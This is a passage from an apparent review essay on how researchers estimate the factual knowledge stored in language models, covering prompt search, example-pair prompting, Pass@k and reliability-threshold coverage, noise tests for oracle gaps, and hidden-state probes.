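| GPT-2, true (Elazar) | 18.2% | 20.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2, true (Dong) | 13.7% | 11.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, false | 3.3% | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| GPT-2, false | 3.0% | 3.9% | 2.8% |

PGDC raised the upper limit for true facts (from 18.2% to 47.7% for GPT-2 on one dataset) but elicited hardly any more false ones. It also elicited no answers in a test about invented organisms, which included a question about the body length of the "Leuciaiaivea" (the expected answer was 8.1 cm).

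AutoPrompt gave very different results when Yin and colleagues used it on individual facts. Adding five tokens to each question made GPT-2 give a chosen false answer 92.4% of the time, Llama 2 88.4%, GPT-J 85.7% and Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama, 33.1%. An upper limit on a model's knowledge based on such a search would be worthless, because the search can usually make the model give whatever answer the researcher chooses.

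### Does the constraint keep the answer out?

The test with false facts is a strong check, but it is easier to pass than it looks. A model that has learned that IBM created IBM Connections already gives "IBM" a high probability, so a prompt for "Adobe" has to overcome that. Hints are a bigger worry when the model hasn't learned the fact, because a small one might be enough to produce the right answer. The test with invented organisms comes closer to this case, but a precise length is much harder to hint at than a country or a language.

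One of the published examples looks like such a hint. The original prompt was "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", and the answer was indigo. PGDC changed the prompt to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Yin and colleagues present the change as leaving the model room to reason, but it also rules out every answer that isn't a dye, so a model that knew nothing about the plant might well guess indigo.

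Three students checked 200 of the prompts for changes in meaning and judged that between 80.5% (for GPT-2) and 86.2% (for Vicuna) kept their meaning. The remaining 14% to 20% matter when the gains are small. For Llama 2, 83.3% of prompts kept their meaning. If the same were true of its successful prompts and the rest were not counted, its 71.4% would fall to about 59%, not far above the 54.8% from ordinary paraphrases. The students judged only whether both prompts could be used to ask about the same fact, so a prompt with an added clue like "natural dye" could pass.

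It would be useful to run the search for several plausible answers to each question, such as indigo, henna and saffron for the plant. If PGDC could elicit all of them, its success with indigo would be little evidence that the model knew the answer.

### How much a prompt can carry

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested how far a short prompt can steer a model when there are no restrictions on what the prompt means. They searched for prompts of up to ten tokens to put in front of passages from Wikipedia. They could make the true next token the model's top prediction at least 97% of the time, and could do the same for the 75 tokens the model considered most likely at least 85% of the time. For some of the least likely tokens, a prompt of four tokens or fewer was enough. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this line of work, reports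 that a theoretical bound on what such prompts can reach grows in proportion to the number of freely chosen tokens.

Vectors can carry much more. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a single input vector for each text without changing the model. With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. This also worked for random sequences of words of up to 792 tokens. The model couldn't have stored those sequences in training, so the vector must have carried them. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, found that with two such vectors a model can produce hundreds of correct tokens in one pass, instead of one at a time.

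The more freely researchers can fit a prompt to a known answer, the weaker the model's correct response is as evidence of what it knows. Picking one answer out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and a single token chosen freely from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry about 17, which is enough to specify the answer. PGDC fits each prompt to the fact it tests, so its constraints matter. But they may not be strict enough, because the published pseudocode has no final step that forces every vector to become a real token.

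A prompt fitted to some facts and tested on others is safer because it can carry general patterns, as OptiPrompt's vectors do, but not the answers to individual test questions. For example, Jang and colleagues raised accuracy on "- Capital of X:" from 0% to 92.1% by adding one fixed direction to the model's internal state just before the answer. A direction derived from birth years, which could hardly have contained the names of the capitals, worked almost as well (91.0%).

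Fine-tuning raises the same problem, since it can bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes telling these apart by measuring how many bits of useful information the training adds to the model's parameters.

### Example pairs instead of templates

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, argue that researchers should not choose the wording at all, because a prompt can contain hints about the answer. For "position held", Jiang and colleagues had found that "x is elected y" did better than "x has the position of y", but "elected" rules out jobs such as professor. Wu and colleagues also worry that picking the best of an unlimited number of prompts leads to overfitting, and that scores partly reflect how well a model understands instructions.

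Their alternative is to show the model pairs of subjects and objects that share the relation, followed by the subject they want to test:

"Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein"

A model that picks up the pattern and knows Einstein's year of birth should continue with 1879. The standard version uses 50 randomly chosen pairs separated by spaces and never names the relation. Wu and colleagues score the answer by calculating the probability of the correct object and of 99 alternatives taken from other facts with the same relation. If an object has several tokens, they multiply the probabilities of each token given those before it. The model gets the fact right if the correct object has the highest probability, so random guessing would score 1%.

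They compared this with templates from Jiang and colleagues on twelve relations and four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters:

| | Mined templates | Human-written templates | Example pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the answer | 32% | 45% | 61% |
| Model chooses from 100 options | 50% | 71% | 78% |

The comparison favours the example pairs because the templates came without examples. The templates were also chosen at random, up to three per relation, and some were very poor. The human-written templates for "native language" include "[X] means", and those listed for "manufacturer" include "[X] is represented by music label". Using a good template for each relation would have been a harder test for the example pairs.

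To isolate the effect of wording, Wu and colleagues ran another experiment on "original broadcaster", in which they kept the example pairs but replaced the space between subject and object with one of six templates. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that most of the gain came from the examples rather than from removing the template. This fits the results of Zhao and colleagues, who more than doubled Llama3-8B's average coverage by adding four examples to their templates. But the result also supports dropping templates, since the wording hardly matters once a model has enough examples.

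The examples in a prompt may also give away answers, because fifty pairs are enough to show a model which answers are common, much as a search learns this from its training facts. Wu and colleagues ran one experiment that works as a check. In a list of 200 Nobel laureates and their birth years, they replaced 40 pairs with invented people and years. Mistral-7B gave the invented years probabilities close to zero, but once the list was long enough, it gave the correct years for real laureates an average probability of about 85%. So the model wasn't getting the real birth years from the pattern alone. The check would be harder to pass for a relation such as "native language", where a few answers cover most people.

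In the same experiment, the invented people had little effect on the model's answers about the real ones, so the method tolerates examples the model doesn't know. Wrong birth years for 40 real laureates harmed the answers much more, especially when they came one after another. The method therefore needs correct facts for every relation.

Some of the scores are suspiciously high. Averaged across models, accuracy was 99.2% for publication dates and 97.6% for "point in time", but only 66.9% for dates of birth. Even Pythia-70M, the smallest model tested, did best on publication dates, and such a small model seems unlikely to have memorised so many of them. Some subjects may contain the year in their names, or the wrong options may be easy to rule out, and removing the template fixes neither problem.

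The method also depends on how likely a model is to continue a bare list. Gemma-7B scored 74.9%, but the version trained for chat scored 51.1%, and nearly all the other chat models also did worse than their base models. Wu and colleagues conclude that chat training reduces the knowledge that can be extracted. The chat models may still have the facts, however, and just be less likely to continue a list of names and numbers.

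Wu and colleagues also qualify what a correct answer shows. A model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Germany to Berlin in the way that it links France to Paris, but it may not know that this relation is called "capital", which a template would test. Success on either kind of prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact elsewhere, for example to work out where the German parliament is.

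## Requiring more than one correct answer, and testing the gap for noise

An upper-limit count gives a fact the same credit whether one template elicits it or a hundred do. Researchers could make the count stricter by requiring more than one template to elicit each fact, and could test how much of the gap between the upper limit and the best single template would arise by chance. Methods for both come from work on reasoning problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) sampled many answers to each problem from the same model, while *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared several models trained from the same starting point. Neither study tested templates. The stricter count is easy to apply to templates, but the chance test needs more data than template studies usually collect.

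### At least one correct answer in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. If there are T problems, and the model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

Pass@k = (1/T) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate the term for that problem as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses 256 answers per problem. The same formula gave the expected upper limit for k templates drawn from the table of five capitals. Upper-limit coverage is therefore much like Pass@k, except that each attempt uses a new wording instead of a new random draw.

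According to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), the measure comes from code generation. It makes sense there because a programmer can often run tests to find out which of k programs works. It is harder to justify for problems with short answers that a model can guess.

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark, it usually does better than the original model on a single attempt, but the original often overtakes it when both get very many. Some researchers concluded that the original could solve more problems and that training had narrowed its range. Dragoi and colleagues objected that many attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. On one set of probability problems, whose correct answers took only 30 different values, the original model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts (a Pass@k of 100%). A program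 that picked one of the 30 values at random each time would solve 97% of such problems within a hundred attempts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, applied Pass@k to factual questions from two datasets. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. Reasoning raised Pass@k for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They concluded that reasoning lets models recall facts that they otherwise almost never could.

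The rise in Pass@k would not establish this by itself. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* points out that more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one, even if the model has no better access to what it knows. But single-answer accuracy also rose, which variety doesn't explain. Replacing the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated many times raised its single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one of the datasets.

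### Coverage at a reliability threshold

Dragoi and colleagues proposed counting a problem only if the model solves it often enough. For a reliability threshold τ between 0 and 1, coverage is the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ:

G(τ) = (1/T) Σ_i 1{p_i ≥ τ}

The term 1{p_i ≥ τ} is 1 when p_i ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. The curve of G(τ) starts high and never rises as the threshold τ increases.

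In one example, model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. With ten attempts, A has a Pass@k of 99.9% and B still has 50%. At a threshold of 0.8, A covers none of the problems and B covers 50%. Pass@k makes A look far better, although B is the better choice if you need reliable answers.

They also proved how the two measures are related. For a single problem with success probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is 0 when p = 0, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so adding up the slope from 0 to p gives back the chance itself:

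1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

A threshold τ contributes to this integral only if p is at least τ, which is also the condition for the problem to count towards G(τ). Averaging over all problems therefore gives

Pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

So Pass@k is a weighted average of coverage at all thresholds. With k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so the area under the curve is ordinary average accuracy. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. Thresholds below 0.1 get 1 − 0.9^k of the weight, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and more than 99.99% for a hundred. In the limit, Pass@k is the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving.

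A small change in the threshold can change coverage a lot. On a harder set of probability problems, the original model did best with many attempts and had the highest coverage at thresholds below 0.01, but its coverage had dropped sharply by 0.025 (one correct answer in forty). Coverage at different thresholds can also distinguish models with nearly the same average. On five kinds of problem, models trained with GRPO and GSPO averaged 17.9% and 18.0%, but GRPO covered more problems at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%) and GSPO covered more at 0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%).

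### The same curve for templates

For templates, p_i can be replaced by the share of templates that elicit a fact. In the table of five capitals, Tokyo has four hits, Lima two, Accra and Vaduz one each, and Funafuti none:

| Hits required, out of four | Facts covered |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 80% |
| At least 2 | 40% |
| At least 3 | 20% |
| All 4 | 20% |

The left end of the curve is upper-limit coverage and the right end is the all-templates rate. The mean of the four figures is 40%, which always equals average coverage because a fact with c hits counts in exactly c of the rows. Faghih and colleagues report a majority score, which is close to requiring half of the wordings to work. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, it was 38.4%, about the same as the average.

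Maximum coverage depends on which template produced each hit, so it can't be read from the curve. If template B had elicited Vaduz and template C had not, the curve would be the same, but maximum coverage would rise from 60% to 80%.

Requiring a few more hits removes most random guesses. Suppose again that a model picks at random from 100 candidate answers under each of 100 templates:

| Hits required, out of 100 | Facts covered by guessing |
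|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 8% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% |

Real templates are less independent than this. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, one guess could produce twenty hits if every paraphrase in a family repeated it. Requiring hits from at least two families would probably guard against this better than requiring any five hits. But no threshold helps against a guess that all templates share, such as answering "French" for everyone.

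Higher thresholds also exclude stored facts that only one wording brings out. If one in five templates always elicits a fact and the others never do, any threshold above 0.2 excludes it. Publishing the whole curve is therefore more informative than picking a single threshold.

### The winner's curse

Zhao and colleagues took the gap between the maximum and the upper limit as a sign that different templates work best for different facts. Cakiroglu and colleagues studied the same kind of gap for models instead of templates. They compared the coverage of the best single model with that of an oracle that picks the best model for each problem.

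The oracle has to use estimates of the models' success probabilities, based on a limited number of answers. The model with the highest estimate on a problem is often one whose estimate is too high by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

Suppose that five models each have a 5% chance of solving a problem, which is below a threshold of 0.10, and each gives 16 answers. Each model has a 19% chance of getting at least two answers right, which is enough to appear to reach the threshold. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 65%, so an oracle using these estimates would often count the problem as covered.

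Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, derived an approximate size for this bias when L equally good models give G answers each:

bias ≈ σ √(2 log L / G)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single answer's score. More candidates make the bias larger, and more answers per candidate make it smaller. With at most ten answers per model, the bias inflated accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%, but a gap remained after correction. Across 16 tests and 21 models from different companies, the best single model averaged 82.4% and the corrected oracle 88.8%, so very different models do seem to have different strengths.

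### Reshuffling the correct answers

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested models that we would expect to differ much less. They trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each copy then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times.

Their test estimates how large a gap would appear if the five models were equally good at each problem. For every problem, they pooled the 80 results, each marked correct or incorrect, and split them at random into five groups of 16. They treated the groups as five new models, calculated the gap, and repeated the process 2,000 times. Reshuffling keeps each problem's difficulty the same but removes any link between a problem and a particular model.

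They also ran a split-half check. For each problem, they chose the best model using eight of each model's answers, then scored the chosen model on its other eight. They chose the best single model the same way. A model chosen because it was lucky on the first eight answers is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the remaining eight.

| Threshold | Observed gap | Average after reshuffling | Reshuffles with a gap at least as large | Split-half gap |
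|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.2 points | 12.5 | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 11.3 points | 9.6 | 7.4% | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 7.5 points | 7.8 | 67% | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 7.5 points | 8.0 | 75% | −0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.10, reshuffling alone reproduced 9.6 points of the 11.3-point gap. When Cakiroglu and colleagues collected 64 new answers per model instead of 16, the gap fell to 5.8 points, and reshuffling reproduced 4.7 of those. The models hadn't changed, so the drop suggests much of the original gap was noise.

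There could still be a true gap, because the test often misses small ones. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, the test detected it only half the time with 16 answers per model, and 90% of the time with 64. It rarely detected a true gap of 2 points, even with 64 answers. Subtracting the reshuffled average also doesn't give the size of the true gap. With 16 answers, the result was only 14% to 35% of the true gap in simulations where that gap was at least 2 points, so the 1.7 points left over at a threshold of 0.10 could come from a considerably larger true gap.

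The test did work when the models had clearly learned different things. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained one model for longer on geometry and another on a broader set of visual maths problems. The oracle beat the better model by 5.4 points, and none of 2,000 reshuffles produced a gap that large.

### Why one answer per template isn't enough

Most template studies use greedy decoding and record a single answer per template. With one answer per template, reshuffling hits within a fact moves them between templates without changing how many the fact has. Lima still has two hits and Funafuti none, so the upper limit stays at 80% after every reshuffle, and the rest of the curve doesn't change either.

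Reshuffling can change only the maximum. In the five-capital table, the maximum averages 60% over all possible reshuffles, exactly the observed figure. This still doesn't show whether C elicits Vaduz because of a lasting link between the fact and the wording or by chance, since either would produce the same single hit.

Collecting several answers doesn't help if one correct answer is still enough. With 16 answers per model, a threshold of 0.05 requires only one of them to be correct, so reshuffling in the study by Cakiroglu and colleagues could change the best single model's coverage but not the oracle's.

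Greedy decoding also hides how close the probabilities of different answers are, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. If a model gives French a probability of 34% and English and German 33% each, greedy decoding produces "French" every time. Repeated sampling would show that the three answers are almost equally likely.

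With fixed answers, selection pushes the estimated gap down instead of up. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) prove this in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* for a pool of models that each give one answer per question. The oracle counts the questions that at least one model got right, so selection doesn't inflate its score. But the best single model is chosen by its score on the same questions, so part of its lead is luck, and subtracting its score makes the estimated gap slightly too small. The same should apply to templates chosen and scored on the same facts.

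### Running the test on templates

A version for templates would treat each template as Cakiroglu and colleagues treat a model. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers for every combination of fact and template.
2. Count a template as eliciting a fact if at least four of the 16 are correct.
3. Calculate the share of facts that any template elicits and the share that the best template elicits, and subtract.
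4. Reshuffle the correct and incorrect answers among the templates within each fact, recalculate the gap, and repeat 2,000 times.
5. Choose the best template for each fact, and the best overall, on half of the answers and score them on the other half.

Suppose five templates produce 80 answers about Vaduz, 16 of them correct. If all 16 came from template C, reshuffling would almost never recreate that pattern, so it would be good evidence of a preference. If each template produced three or four, the pattern would look like chance.

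The reshuffle should also preserve each template's total number of correct answers, because templates differ far more in quality than copies of one model do. When Cakiroglu and colleagues pooled their five models with five smaller, clearly weaker ones, simple reshuffling gave the weak models some of the strong models' successes. This produced an average gap of 14.8 points, almost as large as the observed 15.0. When they kept every model's total fixed, the average gap fell to 10.3 points, and fewer than one reshuffle in a thousand matched the observed gap.

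This stricter reshuffle assumes that a problem's difficulty and a model's quality add up on the log-odds scale:

log [q / (1 − q)] = a + b

where q is the success probability, a depends on the problem and b on the model. If quality works differently, the test can report a preference that isn't there. In one simulation at a threshold of 0.20, it did so 33% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Sampling 16 answers to every prompt in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues would produce more than 100 million answers. Using only 500 facts and 20 templates would reduce that to 160,000. If the answer is a single token, researchers can read its probability directly from BERT instead of sampling, so they could calculate the gap at any threshold without sampling noise.

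Another useful test would compare new wordings with the same number of repeated attempts at one wording. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, did this for programming problems with GPT-4o-mini. A hundred attempts at one prompt solved 82.1% of the problems, and a hundred attempts with varied instructions solved 89.9%. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt gave 81.6%, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself. The varied instructions included advice on how to solve problems, so ordinary rewording might help less.

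Passing all these tests does not prove that a preference reflects stored knowledge. The three templates that always produce "French", "English" and "German" would pass easily, because each is reliably correct for its own group of people. The tests can rule out noise in sampled answers, but detecting prompt bias requires a different check, such as the shuffled answer key.

### Having a correct answer and being able to pick it

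Even a real gap may be useless to someone who doesn't know the answers. Cakiroglu and colleagues tried five kinds of router, which are programs that read a problem and choose which model should answer it. On 23.3% of the problems, some of the five geometry models were above the 0.10 threshold and others were below it. To beat the best single model, a router had to pick a model above the threshold in more than 51.8% of those cases. The best router did so in 58.9% and gained 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Routers did better when the researchers artificially gave each model an advantage on a recognisable type of problem. One router then gained 7.9 of the 14.6 points available.

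Shihab and colleagues found the same difficulty with eight quite different models. The gap between the oracle and the best model ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points on four tests, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of it. Some of the remaining gap may come from lucky guesses that no router could predict. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, at least one model was right 91.3% of the time. With eight random guessers, at least one would be right 90% of the time. The models were much better than random and probably shared many mistakes, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the 91.3% alone is weak evidence that some model knew the answer to nine questions in ten.

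Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, report a similar pattern for seven models on 555 four-option questions:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88.6% |
| Best single model | 95.3% |
| Trained selector | 96.2% |
| Any model correct | 99.8% |

Voting did worse than the best model because weaker models outvoted it. The selector gave more weight to models that had been reliable on other questions, and beat the best model by 0.9 points out of a possible 4.5.

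Templates present the same problem, as Guo and colleagues found when they combined paraphrases. But a failure to pick out the right answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. The model might reliably produce the answer under one template, with nothing in the question to indicate which one.

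## A thousand sampled answers compared with the model's internal states

The rates so far count only answers that a model gives, so they miss any fact that the model has stored but never states. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues looked for such facts in the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sampled a thousand answers to each question and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden states, to predict which answers were correct. The probe sometimes identified the correct answer to a question even when all thousand sampled answers were wrong. It also often failed to select a correct answer that the model had given.

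### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how a model ranks the possible answers, whichever one it produces. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer b. If there are N pairs and S is a way of scoring answers, then

K = (1/N) Σ 1{S(q, a) > S(q, b)}

K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Random scores give about 0.5 on average, and K = 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The definition can average K over several wordings, but the experiment used one wording per relation, so it pooled samples rather than templates.

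External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer after the question, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third, P(True), is the probability that the model outputs yes when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from the probe. If K is higher with the internal score than with any external one, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

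One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
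| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, but K depends only on how the answers are ranked. The example also has a simpler explanation than stored knowledge, because ranking answers that share a word with the question above those that don't would put all eight pairs in the right order. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole correct answer, but this question contains only part of it.

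### The experiment

They tested the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician and which company makes a product. These relations have many possible answers, so they are harder to guess than capitals, of which there are only about 200. But manufacturers and record labels repeat, so a model could still get some right by naming a common one.

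Another language model graded the answers, with more than 99% accuracy against human labels. Requiring an exact match would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. In a pilot for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), adding alternative names to the answer key raised the number of facts counted as known in English from 6 to 30 out of 200.

For 64% of the questions, the thousand samples did not include the answer listed in Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand so that every scoring method had to rank it. The probe had a higher K than any external score for all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

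They also used the scores to choose one answer from the thousand:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common answer | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
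| Probe's choice, Wikidata answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Any sample correct | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

### Knowledge without a hit

For about 56% of the questions, all thousand samples were wrong. A model with even a 0.3% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get all thousand wrong only 5% of the time, so for most of these questions the model had almost no chance of being right.

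Adding the missing Wikidata answers raised the probe's accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. So for about 8% of questions, the probe switched from a wrong answer to a correct one that the model had never sampled. Gekhman and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required that no sample was correct, the model gave the Wikidata answer a probability below 1%, and K was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions.

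An upper-limit count would treat all of these facts as unknown. If the probe is reliable, a model can therefore have stored more facts than the "upper limit" includes, even with a thousand attempts.

Random scoring is unlikely to explain the 7.2%. The published counts for the marriage questions imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, and random scoring would rank one correct answer above 200 wrong ones only about 0.5% of the time. But the 7.2% of all questions makes up only about one in eight of those for which no sampled answer was correct. For the rest, the probe gave no sign that the model fully knew the answer, so a thousand wrong answers are still fair evidence that a fact is absent. A better probe might find more hidden knowledge, since Gekhman and colleagues wanted to show that it exists and did not try to find the best way to read it.

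### Hits without knowledge

At least one sampled answer was correct for 44.3% of questions, about twice the greedy accuracy of 21.2%. The probe selected a correct answer for only 23.7% of questions, so for roughly a fifth of all questions it missed a correct answer that the model had generated. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses.

As with Pass@k, a model given many attempts can produce the right answer by luck. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand samples.

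The differences between the models support this explanation. Gemma had the highest any-sample rate (49.8%) but the lowest probe score when the Wikidata answer was always available (27.6%). Mistral had the lowest any-sample rate (38.9%) but a probe score of 33.9%. Gemma's random samples were half as accurate as its greedy answers, so its samples probably varied more and gave it more chances to be right by luck.

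Still, the probe's failure to choose an answer doesn't prove that the model guessed it, because the model may have stored the fact in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### What the probe could learn in training

A probe raises the same worry as a prompt found by search, because researchers train it on correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 500 questions per relation, none of which appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Like OptiPrompt's vectors, the probe could therefore learn general patterns but not the answers to test questions.

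Gekhman and colleagues chose the training answers so that the probe would not learn either of two patterns that can stand in for correctness. Some earlier studies paired correct answers with made-up wrong ones, which could teach a probe only to recognise answers to which the model assigns low probability. Others labelled the model's own answers as right or wrong. Most right answers then come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't, so a probe can do well by recognising familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues instead used questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled more randomly from the model. Each question therefore appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the probe can't use features of the question alone to tell them apart.

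Likelihood could still help in training, because the greedy answer is usually much more probable than the wrong one. But it can't explain the 7.2%, because the model gave those correct answers very low probabilities, and a preference for likely answers would have ranked them lower.

The form of the answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. The added answers are tidy Wikidata names, while some samples may be incomplete or oddly phrased. A probe that gave higher scores to complete, well-formed names would rank many of the added answers too high. Adding the correct answer to a different question, such as the name of somebody else's spouse, could test this. If the probe almost never ranked that answer first, the 7.2% would be much stronger evidence of stored facts.

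### What later studies found

Several later studies show that visible features of an answer can explain a probe's success. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. They compared methods by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random right answer higher than a random wrong one. AUC resembles K but compares answers across questions. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features, such as length and format, gave an AUC of 0.947, while the probe gave 0.818.

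*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among four sampled answers. In 39 cases with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times, and a selector that used only features like length did so 35 times. Most groups contained an answer with no readable result, and avoiding that answer was often enough to choose correctly. When every answer had to be readable, the probe chose correctly in 27 of 32 cases, compared with 20.7 expected by chance, but the simple selector again did about as well.

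Short names offer fewer clues of this kind than written-out reasoning, so these results don't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. But they show why a probe should be compared with a baseline that uses only the answer text. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) instead balances the training labels so that the answer alone reveals nothing about them.

Another objection is that much of the supposedly hidden information is already in the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that it gave that answer every time. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe. At 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.980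 and 0.989.

This bias can't explain the probe's advantage over P(True) in *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how the scores rank the answers to a question, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Even if a model was too likely to call answers correct, that wouldn't have lowered K for P(True).

Comparisons with output scores on other tests have been less favourable to probes:

- *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes beat P(True) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but that the advantage closed on standard question-answering tests.
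- Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that a simple hidden-state score beat the answer's log probability by up to 32 points on factual tests. They later retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.
- Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, found that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates even when the model answers wrongly or says it is unsure.

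A probe may also measure how hard a question is for models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. For two of the three models, probes that read another model's hidden states did about as well on factual questions as probes that read the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of questions. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes that read the model's own hidden states did about 5% better. They did no better in mathematics. So hidden states seem to contain some information about what a particular model can recall, though less than the probes' overall scores suggest.

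Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. On this view, wrong answers based on a misleading association produce hidden states much like those of correct answers. "BMW" for the Volvo B58 is probably an error of this kind. The probe ranked it below both correct answers, but a single example can't show how often the probe ranks such errors lower.

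*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence that some of the signal is about particular facts. Ruscio and Thompson tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and looked at cases where the model failed to rank the first token of the correct answer highest. In 27% to 31% of these failures, a trained probe ranked that token above the first tokens of up to eight other answers for the same relation. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15% of failures, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight alternatives.

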